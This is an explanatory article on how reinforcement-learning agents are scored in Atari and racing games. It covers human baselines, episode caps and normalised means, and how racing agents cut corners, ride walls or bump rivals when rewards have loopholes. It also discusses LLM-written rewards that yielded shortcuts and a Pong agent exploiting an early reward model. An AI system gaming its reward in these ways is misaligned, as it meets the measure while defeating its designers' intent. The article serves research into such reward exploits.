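In Q*bert, random play earns about 164 points, and the professional tester whose scores most papers use averaged 13,455. Fan, Zhuang and colleagues (2023), in *Learnable Behavior Control*, list a score of 580,328 for Agent57. Against the tester, that gives

(580,328 − 164) / (13,455 − 164) ≈ 43.65, or 4,365%

Toromanoff and colleagues proposed using human world records instead, which they took from the Twin Galaxies website in July 2019. The Q*bert record was 2,400,000 points, so the same play gives

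(580,328 − 164) / (2,400,000 − 164) ≈ 0.24, or 24%

The table repeats the calculation for other games.

| Game | Tester | World record | Agent57 against the tester | Agent57 against the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantis | 29,028 | 10,604,840 | 9,371% | 14% |
| Star Gunner | 10,250 | 77,400 | 8,751% | 1,093% |
| Q*bert | 13,455 | 2,400,000 | 4,365% | 24% |
| Breakout | 30.5 | 864 | 2,739% | 91% |
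| Montezuma's Revenge | 4,753 | 1,219,200 | 197% | 0.8% |
| Private Eye | 69,571 | 101,800 | 115% | 78% |

Changing the baseline also changes which games an agent seems strong at. Agent57 seems far better at Atlantis than at Private Eye when compared with the tester, but far worse when compared with the records. If the tester's score is set to 100%, the median record is about 4,400%, while the median score of Rainbow, a leading agent in 2019, was about 200%.

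### Who was the tester?

The first human reference scores for the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE) came from a player who had never used an Atari 2600 before. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012) reports this player's average score over five episodes of selected games.

The usual human baseline comes from *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2015), which compared the deep Q-network with a professional games tester. The tester practised each game for about two hours, then played around 20 episodes of up to five minutes. The tester used the same emulator as the agent, at normal speed and without sound, and could not pause, save or reload. The network trained on about 38 days of play per game, and its test episodes also lasted up to five minutes.

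Mnih and colleagues considered the network comparable to the tester if it reached at least 75% of the tester's score, which it did in 29 of 49 games. "Human-level" in the title therefore includes games in which the agent scored up to a quarter less than the tester.

Toromanoff and colleagues sometimes call this baseline a beginner's, which is unfair to a professional tester, though two hours is little time to learn a game. In Centipede, an agent can score 12,890 points by holding the joystick up and to the right and firing throughout the game, which is more than the tester's average of 11,963 in the 2015 paper (later tables list 12,017).

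People also score more when they have longer to think. *Atari-HEAD* (2019) is a dataset of human play with eye tracking in which players had enough time for each decision. They matched or beat the world records in eight games. In six others they were still playing when the two-hour limit ended the session, and could have passed the record by continuing. Agents normally have the same advantage because the emulator waits while the network chooses an action, whereas the 2015 tester had to react in real time.

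### Six times the time, six times the score

An episode cap ends a game after a fixed time even if the player is still alive. The 2012 paper set the cap at five minutes, or 18,000 frames, because a few games might otherwise never end. Later papers, including those on Rainbow, raised it to 30 minutes but kept comparing agents with the human tester's five-minute scores.

In easy games such as Atlantis, where the player shoots down ships attacking a city, a good agent never dies. Its score is roughly proportional to the time allowed, so a 30-minute cap gives about six times the score of a five-minute cap. If Agent57 earned its 1,528,842 points at a steady rate, it had about 255,000 after five minutes. The same play under a five-minute cap would give a normalised score of about 1,500% instead of 9,371%. The human tester may have lost before five minutes were up, so a longer limit might not have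 raised the human score.

The cap also hides differences between good agents. Toromanoff and colleagues point out that Rainbow and two other agents of the time, Ape-X and IQN, have almost the same scores in Atlantis and Video Pinball. All three survive until the cap, so the small differences in their scores do not show which algorithm is better. Without the cap, one might play for an hour and another for a week.

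Papers do not always apply the time limit they state. "Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms", which introduced PPO, reported 2,311,815 points in Atlantis. Toromanoff and colleagues judged this score almost certainly wrong because it seemed impossible in 30 minutes. At Agent57's scoring rate, it would take about 45 minutes. "A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning" contained the same kind of mistake in its results for C51, an agent that predicts the whole distribution of returns. A later version of the paper includes an erratum.

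Fan and colleagues report a newer Atlantis score for their own agent, 3,824,506 points, that also seems too high for a 30-minute episode. At Agent57's scoring rate, it would take about 75 minutes. They give the episode limit as 30 minutes in one place and 100,000 frames in another. If the 100,000 counted decisions of four frames each, an episode could last 111 minutes, which would explain the score. Otherwise, their agent scored much faster than Agent57, and the PPO result may have been possible after all.

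### What SABER changed

Toromanoff and colleagues proposed a stricter protocol, SABER (Standardized Atari BEnchmark for Reinforcement learning). SABER extends the recommendations of Machado and colleagues and applies the same rules in training and testing.

| Setting | SABER rule |
|---|---|
| Sticky actions | The game repeats the previous action with probability 0.25 |
| Actions | All 18, including those with no effect in a particular game |
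| Lives signal | Not available to the agent |
| Longest episode | 100 hours, in practice no limit |
| Longest time without a reward | Five minutes |
| Reported score | Average of 100 consecutive training episodes, after 10, 50, 100 and 200 million frames |
| Human baseline | World records, available for 58 of 61 games |

Agents looked much weaker under stricter rules. Rainbow's published scores had a median of 4.20% with a 30-minute cap and the records as the baseline. When Toromanoff and colleagues retrained it with sticky actions, all 18 actions and no lives signal, the median was 2.61%. This drop of 1.59 percentage points is almost as large as the 1.8-point gap between Rainbow and the much older deep Q-network when both trained under the same rules.

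Harder games account for only part of that drop. The published scores came from the best version of each agent during training, whereas the new ones are averages over training episodes. Toromanoff and colleagues also used their own implementation and had the resources for only one run of most games.

They then varied the time limit for Rainbow and for Rainbow-IQN, their improved version. All percentages in the table use the records as the baseline.

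| Time limit | Rainbow: median | Rainbow: mean | Rainbow: records beaten | Rainbow-IQN: median | Rainbow-IQN: mean | Rainbow-IQN: records beaten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 2.35% | 14.86% | 0 | 2.61% | 17.62% | 0 |
| 30 minutes | 2.61% | 17.09% | 1 | 2.81% | 20.18% | 1 |
| None | 2.83% | 24.54% | 3 | 3.13% | 30.89% | 4 |

The time limit makes little difference to the median, because in most games these agents die long before reaching it. It has a much larger effect on the mean and on the number of records beaten. Three of the four records Rainbow-IQN beat were in Atlantis, Defender and Asteroids, where the agent was still scoring after 100 hours. Toromanoff and colleagues counted such games as 200% of the record when calculating the mean.

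Removing the cap also gives agents more time to exploit the scoring. In Bank Heist, the agent learned that a bonus reappears whenever it changes level, and collected the same bonus until time ran out. The five-minute rule cannot stop this loop because the agent keeps scoring. At a hypothetical rate of 10 points per second, the agent would score 3,000 points in five minutes and 3.6 million in 100 hours. A cap limits the points gained from such loops, but it also penalises agents that play well for a long time.

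Most of the gap between the agents' scores and the records has other causes. In River Raid, for example, the player flies a plane that needs fuel, and can either shoot a fuel container for immediate points or collect it to keep flying. The agents did not learn to treat fuel as valuable, so they died quickly.

### From one tester to 24 world records

In 2020, Agent57 beat the human tester in all 57 games of the standard set, but some of the margins were small. In Skiing it scored −4,203 against the tester's −4,337, a difference of about 1.3 seconds if each point is a hundredth of a second. Fan and colleagues add that its published results are its highest scores during training, which favours it in close games.

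Ecoffet and colleagues, whose Go-Explore appeared at about the same time as Agent57, objected that Agent57's tests were easier and mostly deterministic. Their own trained networks beat the standard human baseline with sticky actions, but they trained networks on only 11 games. These games were either known to be hard to explore or still had below-human scores from the best earlier agents.

MuZero, which learns a model of the game and plans with it, beat the tester in 51 games. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) introduced MEME, an agent that beat the tester in all 57 games within 390 million frames, or about 75 days of play, per game. On average, MEME needed 63 times fewer frames than Agent57.

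Jiajun Fan argued in *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) that the usual human baseline is far below the best human play, which makes claims of superhuman performance misleading. *Generalized Data Distribution Iteration* (2022), which Fan co-wrote, normalises scores against human world records and also counts how many of those records an agent has beaten.

LBC, a 2023 agent from Fan and colleagues, learns how to mix three policies with different discount factors and reward scales. They report that it surpassed 24 world records after a billion frames, compared with 18 for Agent57 and 16 for MEME. They did not use sticky actions, so the result does not meet SABER's rules.

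LBC's results are more mixed when compared with the 2019 list of records, which covers 54 of the same games. LBC beat the record in 18 of them and equalled it in four: Boxing, Breakout, Chopper Command and Pong. The total of 24 therefore seems to include ties, plus Double Dunk and Tennis, for which the 2019 list has no record. Counting ties is reasonable in Pong and Breakout, where the maximum scores are 21 and 864. But LBC scored less than 10% of the record in 15 of the 54 games, and its median score was about 57% of the record.

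Some of its scores may be too low. In seven games the reported average is exactly 999,999, which suggests that the score counter or the researchers' software could not record a higher score. The records for Phoenix, Road Runner and Video Pinball are all above two million, so no agent could beat them with such a limit.

### How one game can carry a mean

Normalised scores have no upper limit, so a single game can dominate an average. Suppose an agent uses the blinking-pyramid bug in Q*bert to earn 975,000 points. Its normalised score against the tester would be about 7,335%, which adds 129 percentage points to the mean over 57 games. If the agent only matched random play in the other 56 games, its mean would still be above 100%, the level usually called superhuman, while its median would be 0%.

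With the record as the baseline, the same bug counts for 41% and adds less than one percentage point to the mean.

The risk of inflation is greatest when the tester did little better than random play. In Video Pinball, the random agent that Toromanoff and colleagues used scored 15,721 and the tester scored 17,668, a difference of 1,947 points. On a scale where random play is 0% and the tester is 100%, the world record of 89,218,328 is about 4.6 million %. The mean of the world records across games is about 99,300%, and Video Pinball accounts for roughly 85% of it. Fan and colleagues list random play in Video Pinball at 0 points, which would reduce the record to about 505,000%.

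LBC's average has a similar problem. Its mean score relative to the human tester is 10,078%, more than twice Agent57's 4,762%, but its median of 1,666% is lower than Agent57's 1,933%. Without James Bond (227,638%) and Krull (55,464%), LBC's mean would fall by about half, to 5,297%. Several research groups have seen agents farm points in Krull, though one can't tell from the score whether LBC did so.

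Fan and colleagues reply that LBC's median rises to 1,934% if they report the highest score during training, as they say Agent57's researchers did. The two medians are then almost equal, which shows how much a ranking can depend on the scores researchers report.

A median limits the influence of any single game, but it ignores how badly an agent does in its worst games. Another solution is to cap each game's score at the baseline, or 100%, before taking the mean. The mean can then reach 100% only if the agent at least matches the baseline in every game, so an exploit in one game cannot make up for failure in another.

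### Are world records a fair baseline?

The main argument for using human records as the baseline is that they show how much room for improvement remains. Researchers tested Go programs against champions, and it seems reasonable to hold Atari agents to the same standard before calling them superhuman, rather than compare them with people who have trained for two hours.

However, Toromanoff and colleagues note that the record holders often needed several hours, so an agent capped at 30 minutes may have no chance to match them. Agent57 reached only 14% of the record in Atlantis partly because of the cap. If it could keep up its scoring rate, it would pass the record after about three and a half hours.

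Removing the time limit can favor the agent, because it does not tire. In Montezuma's Revenge, Go-Explore's networks with built-in game knowledge beat the human record of about 1.2 million points within the 400,000 frames (about 111 minutes) that OpenAI Gym allows. With no limit, one agent frequently scored over 40 million in about 58 hours of continuous play. The human record does not show how well a person would play if they could concentrate for that long.

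A record is also the best result from many attempts by many people, whereas researchers usually report an agent's average. Records vary in quality. Agent57 scored almost eleven times the record in Star Gunner, which may mean that few people had seriously tried to break it. Some entries on the 2019 list are estimates because the original record was a time or distance instead of points, as in Enduro.

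Human players know exploits too, such as the free jump with Coily in Q*bert and the treasure room curse in Montezuma's Revenge. The published record scores do not show whether the record holders used them. If they did, measuring agents against those records rewards the use of exploits, and an agent that plays the game as intended may never catch up. If the rules for human records forbid exploits but the agent uses them, the comparison favours the agent.

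Most readers want to know whether the agent plays better than a skilled person under the same conditions, and neither baseline shows this. Testing it would require several experienced players for each game, with the same time limit as the agent, and recordings that others could check for exploits.

### Where the comparison stands in 2025 and 2026

In 2025, agents still scored well below human records on average. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that LBC scored 76.67% on SABER's version of the mean and that no agent reached an average of 80% of the human records.

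Many researchers still use the old baseline. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, from July 2026, normalises scores with the 2015 tester's results, which it labels "professional-human".

Programs without neural networks can now come close to the human tester's level. In *Learning Beyond Gradients*, Weng (2026) had OpenAI's coding agent Codex write and revise a program for each of the 57 games, with a budget of 20 million frames per attempt. Codex made six attempts at each game, three using screen images and three using the console's memory. When the better type of input was used for each game, the programs reached a median of 83% of the tester's level, compared with 80% and 98% for two standard versions of PPO. The best single attempt at each game gave a median of 118%.

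Whether the median is above or below the tester's level therefore depends on whether average or best attempts are used. The environment also had no sticky actions. In Montezuma's Revenge, one program earned 400 points by following an essentially fixed route, whereas in Breakout, a program that tracked the ball reached the maximum of 864 points in all three test games.

The benchmark *AtariBench* (Fu, Huo and colleagues, November 2026) tests general-purpose models that take images and text as input, such as Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, on 20 Atari games. Every run lasts exactly 30 seconds of game time, and a game that ends early restarts at once. The researchers chose this rule because, with normal endings, a short instruction to survive could change both the length of an episode and the score.

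The fixed window gives every model the same playing time, so none can gain points by surviving longer. It also reduces the penalty for dying, and the scores don't show whether a model could keep playing well for an hour. Fu and colleagues rank the models against one another, against random play and, in 16 games, against PPO agents trained for each game. The PPO agents came first in 14 of those games.

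## How do racing agents cut corners and ride walls, and what stops them?

A lap time is a better measure of driving than most Atari scores are of play, but it is hard to learn from. Fuchs, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Super-Human Performance in Gran Turismo Sport Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, explain that a lap time is a very sparse signal, so an agent can hardly tell which of its actions affected it. An agent that makes ten decisions a second makes 760 in a 76-second lap. A reward for winning would come even less often. Researchers therefore usually reward racing agents for speed or for progress along the track, which also rewards cutting corners and sliding along walls.

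### Progress along the centre line

Fuchs and colleagues, at Sony and the University of Zurich, used Gran Turismo Sport, a realistic driving simulator for the PlayStation 4. At every step they found the point on the track's centre line closest to the car and measured its distance along the line, cpₜ. The progress reward is the increase since the last step:

r_prog = cpₜ − cpₜ₋₁

A car that covers more track in a given time finishes its lap sooner. *Vision based driving agent for race car simulation environments* (2025) derives the same progress reward from the time difference to a reference lap. If the reference car follows the centre line at constant speed, the change in that difference at each step reduces to the progress made in that step. Reversing loses the points earned by driving forwards, so an agent gains almost nothing by circling on the spot, as the boat in CoastRunners did.

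Rewarding progress along the track closely matches minimizing lap time only if the discount factor is high enough. Fuchs and colleagues used γ = 0.98 for one car and 0.982 for the other, so a metre of progress four seconds away counted less than half as much as a metre now. They note that this gives the agent less reason to brake, since braking loses progress immediately and gains it back only later.

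### Two ways to cheat a hairpin

An invented track shows how both exploits work. A hairpin with a radius of 20 metres and a centre line 63 metres long joins two parallel straights 40 metres apart.

A car that stays five metres inside the centre line drives 47 metres round the bend but earns credit for the full 63. This is legal, and good drivers do something similar. But a car can turn off 200 metres before the hairpin and drive 40 metres across the grass to the other straight. Halfway across, the nearest point on the centre line jumps from one straight to the other, and the car earns 200 + 63 + 200 = 463 metres of progress in a single step. The formula contains no track limits, so it rewards both shorter routes in the same way.

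The wall offers a different saving. Suppose the tyres can accelerate the car by at most 12 m/s² in any direction except forwards. The car can then take the hairpin at no more than √(12 × 20) ≈ 15.5 metres per second. If it arrives at 50, it has to start braking 94 metres before the bend. Alternatively, it can keep going at full speed and let the outer wall push it round. If the wall follows the same curve and does all the turning, friction slows the car according to

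v = v₀ · e^(−μθ)

Here v₀ is the speed on arrival, θ the angle turned so far and μ the coefficient of friction between car and wall. The table compares the two options for μ = 0.7, starting at the braking point. After the bend, both cars accelerate at 5 m/s² until they reach 50 m/s again.

| | Braking | Sliding along the wall |
|---|---|---|
| Time to the end of the hairpin | 6.9 s | 6.5 s |
| Speed at the end of the hairpin | 15.5 m/s | 5.5 m/s |
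| Time to a point 247 m further on | 14.3 s | 15.4 s |
| Discounted progress, γ = 0.98 | 141 | 146 |
| Discounted progress, γ = 0.9896 | 307 | 298 |

Sliding along the wall loses 1.1 seconds compared with braking, but an agent with a discount factor of γ = 0.98 prefers it because the loss comes later, on the straight. At γ = 0.9896, which a later Gran Turismo agent used, braking has the higher discounted return. If the wall is more slippery (μ = 0.3), the sliding car leaves the hairpin sooner and faster than the braking car, so raising the discount factor would not stop the agent from sliding. An agent may therefore ride the wall because it gives too little weight to later losses or because sliding is actually quicker.

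### Rally cars on the guard rail

Wall riding had already turned up in a rally game, World Rally Championship 6. Perot, Jaritz and colleagues (2017), in *End-to-End Driving in a Realistic Racing Game with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, first tried a reward that other researchers had used in a simpler racing game. It depends on the car's speed v and the angle θ between the car and the road:

R = v · cos θ

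A car that slides along a guard rail points in the same direction as the road, so it receives the full reward for its speed. Perot and colleagues subtracted the distance d from the middle of the road:

R = v · (cos θ − d)

After 80 million steps, the agent with the new reward drove at 88.0 km/h, 5.1 km/h faster than the one with the old reward, and crashed 0.9 times per kilometre instead of 6.2. According to the paper, sliding along the rail slows the car down.

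A year later, largely the same team found the opposite effect on speed. In *End-to-End Race Driving with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jaritz, de Charette and colleagues (2018) report that the distance term reduced hits from 9.2 to 2.3 per kilometre but also reduced the average speed from 106.3 to 91.4 km/h. The controls had changed since the earlier paper, with additions including a handbrake for drifting, and this comparison used a single track. As in the hairpin example, whether hitting the wall slows the car seems to depend on the details. In both papers, the distance term makes the driving much cleaner.

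It also discourages good racing. A fast driver uses the whole width of the road, but Jaritz and colleagues' cars stayed near the middle and did not take turns on the inside. The researchers blame the network's lack of anticipation. The discount factor may have contributed. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) lists it as 0.99 with 30 decisions a second, which halves the value of a reward 2.3 seconds away.

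Jaritz and colleagues also tried a reward that penalised distance only once the car had left the road, which would have let it take a racing line. This led to more hits than their other two distance-based rewards, but still far fewer than the original reward. They suspect that a reward that is constant across the road is harder to learn from.

Another option is to reward the agent for following a planned racing line. *Unifying F1TENTH Autonomous Racing* (2024) compared rewards for small-scale race cars over 50,000 training steps. Agents trained with this trajectory-aided reward completed about 90% of the track on average, compared with about 50% for agents rewarded for progress alone. The trajectory-aided reward helps an agent learn quickly, but someone has to work out a good line first.

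### A penalty that grows with speed

Fuchs and colleagues saw the same behaviour in Gran Turismo Sport. With the progress reward alone, their agents did not brake for sharp curves but ground along the walls. Adding a fixed penalty for touching a wall did not solve the problem. Depending on its size, the agents either ignored it or braked fully and stood still so as not to risk any contact. What worked was a penalty proportional to the square of the car's speed:

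rₜ = r_prog − c_w · ‖vₜ‖² while the car touches a wall

rₜ = r_prog otherwise

Here vₜ is the car's velocity and c_w, which is 0.0005 in their experiments, sets the strength of the penalty. They justify squaring the velocity by the car's kinetic energy, since a faster car loses more energy when it hits a wall.

Another invented example shows why a fixed penalty is hard to set. On a track with slippery walls, a car that brakes properly covers 300 metres in ten seconds. A car that scrapes round the hairpin covers 340 metres and touches the wall for 20 steps at 30 metres per second. A beginner that keeps hitting walls covers 150 metres, with 60 steps of contact at 10 metres per second. The table gives each car's total undiscounted reward.

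| Driving | No penalty | 1 point per step of contact | 5 points per step of contact | 0.01 × speed² per step of contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braking properly | 300 | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Scraping round the hairpin | 340 | 320 | 240 | 160 |
| Beginner | 150 | 90 | −150 | 90 |
| Parked | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a penalty of 1 point, scraping the wall is still the best choice, because the car loses 20 points but gains 40 metres. With a penalty of 5 points, braking properly is best, but a beginner can't do that yet. Its best available option is to park, and a parked car never learns to brake for a bend. Only a fixed penalty between 2 and 2.5 points avoids both problems.

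Squaring the speed in the penalty makes the range of workable coefficients much wider. With any coefficient between about 0.0022 and 0.025, scraping no longer gains reward and the beginner still doesn't park, because the penalty falls mainly on fast contact. The example doesn't cover a beginner that hits walls at high speed, which the squared penalty would punish harshly.

The agents of Fuchs and colleagues learned to brake early and swing from the outside of a curve to the inside and back out. The researchers compared them with players' personal bests from online competitions:

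| Setting | Agent | Fastest player | Median player | Number of players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: Audi TT Cup | 1:15.913 | 1:16.062 | 1:22.300 | 52,303 |
| B: Mazda Demio | 1:39.408 | 1:39.445 | 1:47.259 | 28,083 |
| C: Audi TT Cup, harder track | 2:06.701 | 2:07.319 | 2:13.980 | 52,335 |

This is a much stronger human baseline than the one tester in most Atari papers. The players included World Cup contenders, and each lap time is a player's personal best. The agent still reacted faster, in about 4 milliseconds compared with roughly 200 for a person. When the researchers delayed its responses by 100 milliseconds without retraining it, it braked too late for the sharpest curve, hit the wall and lost 1.4 seconds.

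The agent also drove close to walls it had learned not to touch. A leading Gran Turismo player told the researchers he could drive the same line but would hit the wall in 999 of 1,000 attempts.

### What each of GT Sophy's rewards was for

These agents drove alone, but Sony AI built GT Sophy to race against people, which required more rules. *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) describes a reward with up to eight terms, weighted by hand for each track.

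| Term | Value at each step, before weighting | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Progress | Metres gained along the centre line, or zero while off course | Drive fast |
| Off course | −(time off course) × speed² | Stop the car cutting corners |
| Wall | −(time touching a wall) × speed² | Teach the car to avoid walls |
| Tyre slip | −(slip ratio, at most 1) × (slip angle), summed over the tyres | Keep the car under control |
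| Passing | Metres gained on nearby cars, negative for metres lost | Make the car overtake and defend |
| Any collision | −1 during contact with another car | Discourage collisions and pushing |
| Rear-end collision | −(difference in velocity)² on hitting a car in front | Discourage bumping from behind |
| Unsporting collision | −1 for collisions that the agent probably caused | Punish clear offences without making the car timid |

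The reward uses two terms to discourage corner cutting because neither is enough alone. In the hairpin example, withholding progress while the car is on the grass would cancel the 463-metre gain, but the car would still avoid slowing down for the bend and would miss only a second or two of progress. The off-course penalty also subtracts directly from the reward, and subtracts more at higher speeds.

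Wurman and colleagues used the game's definition of "off course", which applies when at least three of a car's tyres are over the limit. The edges of the track would have worked poorly as the boundary because drivers are allowed to use many of the kerbs and paved areas beyond them.

Cars go so fast on the Circuit de la Sarthe, home of the 24 Hours of Le Mans, that a penalty proportional to the square of speed would have become enormous. The researchers made it proportional to speed instead and doubled it in two chicanes (tight left-right bends) that are easy to cut. On this track, they also left out the tyre-slip term and added the penalty for unsporting collisions.

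When agents were trained without the off-course penalty on another track, Lago Maggiore, valid laps fell from 98% to 90%, and the average lap time rose from 114.47 to 115.07 seconds. The penalty seems to have helped the agents find a faster line on this track, as well as a legal one.

Staying well inside the limits can still slow an agent down. *Residual-MPPI* (2024) tested ways of adapting a trained GT Sophy so that it left the course less often. The original completed a lap in 117.8 seconds with 93 steps off course. One adapted version took 122.9 seconds with 4 steps off course, and another took 131.1 seconds with 2. The slowest drove in the middle of the road, much like the rally cars.

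Wurman and colleagues added the passing bonus because an agent rewarded only for progress learned to follow a fast opponent, which earned a lot of reward without risking a crash. The bonus counts cars from 20 metres behind the agent to 40 metres ahead. It is symmetric so that an agent cannot earn points by repeatedly dropping back and overtaking.

### Sportsmanship without a rulebook

Human judges, called stewards, decide whether to penalize a driver for a collision. Their rules are ambiguous and depend on context, and the game data given to GT Sophy showed only that two cars had touched, not who was at fault. Sony AI's *Don’t Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* (2022) describes how the team tried to turn the stewards' judgement into a reward.

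The first version penalised every collision, including those that opponents caused. The agents braked too cautiously and gave way when others approached. With very large penalties, an agent pulled over, waited for the other cars to pass and then drove alone.

The team then tried to penalise only the collisions that the agent caused. It had too few labelled examples to train a classifier, so it wrote rules for assigning blame, based on conversations with stewards. Every set of rules had loopholes, and the agents found ways to hit opponents without a penalty. In an internal test a week before the first public race in July 2021, the agents pushed cars out of the way and blocked others aggressively. The testers said that stewards would throw such drivers out.

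Sony AI's *Gran Turismo Sophy™, Five Years On* (2026) says the agents were crashing into opponents "on purpose". The earlier account supports a simpler explanation, that the reward did not penalize some collisions that helped the agents.

The solution combined a small penalty for any collision, which closed the loopholes, with larger penalties for clear offences. The small penalty no longer made the agents timid, which Sony AI attributes to better driving skills and a better choice of training opponents. Agents that trained only against the game's own simple drivers caused many collisions, while those that trained against aggressive opponents learned to keep away from other cars and became uncompetitive.

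To supplement the formula, a committee reviewed statistics and videos of the trained agents, and test drivers raced the final candidates. The team also used a separate policy for the first 2,100 metres of the race at Sarthe, where the cars bunch up before a chicane.

Four GT Sophy cars lost the July team event against four leading players by 70 points to 86, but won the October rematch by 104 to 52. At Sarthe in October, they received two penalties for excessive contact, while the human team received one penalty and two warnings.

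### When a language model writes the reward

GT Sophy's reward took years of expert work. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) had the language model GPT-4o write rewards from a one-sentence goal to win races while obeying the rules and showing good sportsmanship. The model produced ten reward functions per round. A filter picked five, and the researchers trained an agent on each. GPT-4.1 then compared the agents' driving using video and race data, and a person commented on the best one. After four rounds, the researchers trained a final agent at full length.

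Some of the agents took illegal shortcuts. Ma and colleagues do not identify the shortcuts or the reward functions that led to them, but they added a check to the evaluation. They counted an agent as valid only if it spent no more time off course, and no more time touching other cars, than the worst of five GT Sophy agents.

| Method | Valid agents | Better than GT Sophy |
|---|---|---|
| Several rewards per round, with human comments | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
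| One reward per round, with human comments | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Several rewards per round, with a language model's comments | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

A person's comments made the largest difference. In the fully automatic version, a language model described the agent's behaviour instead, using summaries of short clips covering at most the first three minutes of a race. The model had instructions not to judge whether the behaviour was good or bad, which discouraged it from objecting to an obvious shortcut as a human viewer would have. The study does not test whether these instructions caused the failures, and newer models might do better.

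The reward functions mostly had sensible terms. In the version with ten valid agents, all 200 included progress, a penalty for leaving the track and a term against collisions, but only 3.5% specifically penalised overtaking outside the track limits. The weights were at least part of the problem. Ma and colleagues adjusted the weights in rewards that had produced two poor agents until the results matched those of a successful reward almost perfectly on recorded driving. Rewards that agree on ordinary driving can still differ in the situations that an agent learns to seek out, and in one case the retrained agent finished higher but collided more often.

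Agents that drive using camera images need similar penalties. *A Super-human Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Autonomous Racing in Gran Turismo* (2024) still used progress along the centre line as the main reward, but included a wall penalty to stop the agent from using walls to change direction quickly. Its wall and off-course penalties were proportional to speed rather than to speed squared.

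*A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing* (Lee, Seno and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that races against other cars using only a camera view and onboard sensors. During training, the network that predicts the agent's returns also receives exact positions. Sony AI reports that the agent consistently won against 19 opponents on three tracks, even when it started last.

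Exact positions can also be used to evaluate an agent but not to train it. *Training a Conditioned Video Game Agent on a VLM Annotated Dataset* (2026) did this in TrackMania, another racing game. A plugin read the car's position, and one of the scores calculated from it was 1 in the central 40% of the road and fell to 0 at the edges. The researchers used these scores only to test whether the agent followed its instructions, so the agent could not learn to exploit them.

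### Penalty, early ending or different physics?

Dharna and colleagues recommend changing the reward to stop reward exploits, and fixing bugs or adding constraints to stop environment exploits. Wall riding counts as either kind, because the progress reward does not distinguish sliding along a wall from driving the bend properly, and the game lets the car survive the slide.

Penalties are the most flexible remedy because they can increase with speed or the severity of a collision. They also require the most tuning, and a penalty weight that suits one track may not suit another.

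Ending the episode when the car leaves the track needs less tuning. The car forfeits all its future progress, which at 50 metres per second and ten decisions a second is worth

5 / (1 − γ)

or 250 metres at γ = 0.98 and about 480 at γ = 0.9896. That is enough to deter most shortcuts, but not the 463-metre jump at the lower discount factor if the car receives the points before the episode ends. The cost is also the same for a small mistake as for a deliberate cut, and the agent gets no practice in returning to the track.

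Researchers often combine early termination with a penalty. *Self driving algorithm for an active four wheel drive racecar* (2025) ends the episode and subtracts a further penalty if the car leaves the track, suffers damage or makes too little progress. Ending the episode for lack of progress also prevents the agent from parking forever. But the rally reward turns negative when the car is too far from the middle of the road, so an agent trained on it could come to prefer ending the episode early, as in Atari games that deduct points.

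Changing the physics directly reduces the advantage of riding the wall. In the hairpin example, raising the wall's friction coefficient from 0.3 to 0.7 makes the slide slower than braking, although an agent with γ = 0.98 still prefers it. At a coefficient of 1, the slide is worth 121 and braking is worth 141, so the agent should brake even without a penalty.

Fuchs and colleagues did not have this option, because they could control the cars but had no access to the simulator. Changing the physics would also have made their comparison with human players unfair. An official update in April 2020 changed how one of the cars handled, so the old player times were no longer comparable in two of the three settings. The researchers retrained their agent for one of these settings and compared it with 71,005 new players, and it beat the fastest by 0.089 seconds.

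## Do rewards from human feedback, novelty or language models prevent score farming?

In the cases so far, the reward came from a game's score or a formula that researchers wrote. Researchers have also tried rewards based on people's judgements of the agent's play, on how unfamiliar a situation is, and on a language model's estimate of progress. OpenAI suggested using human feedback in 2016 as a remedy for the CoastRunners exploit. In game experiments, each of the three types of reward has stopped some exploits and led to new ones.

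### How people's choices become a reward

An agent may need thousands of hours of play, so nobody can judge every step. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, therefore trained a second network, the reward model, to predict people's judgements. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better clip or called them equal. The reward model gives every step a number, and adding these up gives totals R₁ and R₂ for the two clips. The predicted probability that a person prefers the first clip is

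P = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

With totals of 2 and 1, for example, the probability is 73%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made more probable. Because people make mistakes, the researchers assumed a 10% chance of a random answer, which lowers the 73% to 71%.

The agent learns from the predicted rewards by ordinary reinforcement learning while contractors compare clips of its latest play. It receives no score and no signal when it loses a life or the game ends, because those signals would reveal part of the task.

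The researchers tried this on seven Atari games with 5,500 human comparisons each, which took about five hours and covered less than 1% of the agent's play. They also tested synthetic labels, where a program always prefers the clip that earned more points. In Beam Rider and Pong, 3,300 synthetic labels were enough to match or nearly match an agent trained on the score. In Space Invaders and Breakout, the agents improved but never reached that level. Human labels mostly worked as well as synthetic ones or slightly worse, though the researchers did only one run per game with human labels.

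Enduro was the exception. Random actions rarely get a car past its rivals, so the policy-gradient method A3C learns little from the score. The contractors in effect shaped the reward by hand, because they tended to prefer any clip in which the car made progress towards passing, and the agent they trained beat A3C.

These results do not show whether human feedback stops farming. Other researchers had seen score exploits in both Beam Rider and Seaquest, but an agent that gave up an exploit would score lower and so look worse. In a separate experiment, the researchers used about 1,300 comparisons to teach an Enduro agent to stay level with other cars instead of passing them, so human feedback can override a game's scoring rule. But some farming is hard to spot in a clip of a second or two. The kangaroo punching a monkey looks like good play, and only a longer clip would show that she never climbs.

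### Can an agent exploit the reward model?

Christiano and colleagues also tried collecting all the comparisons at the start of training. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but did not try to win any, so rallies repeated the same sequence endlessly. The reward model had seen only early play and had learned only part of the real reward. Human error was not the cause, because the labels in this test were synthetic.

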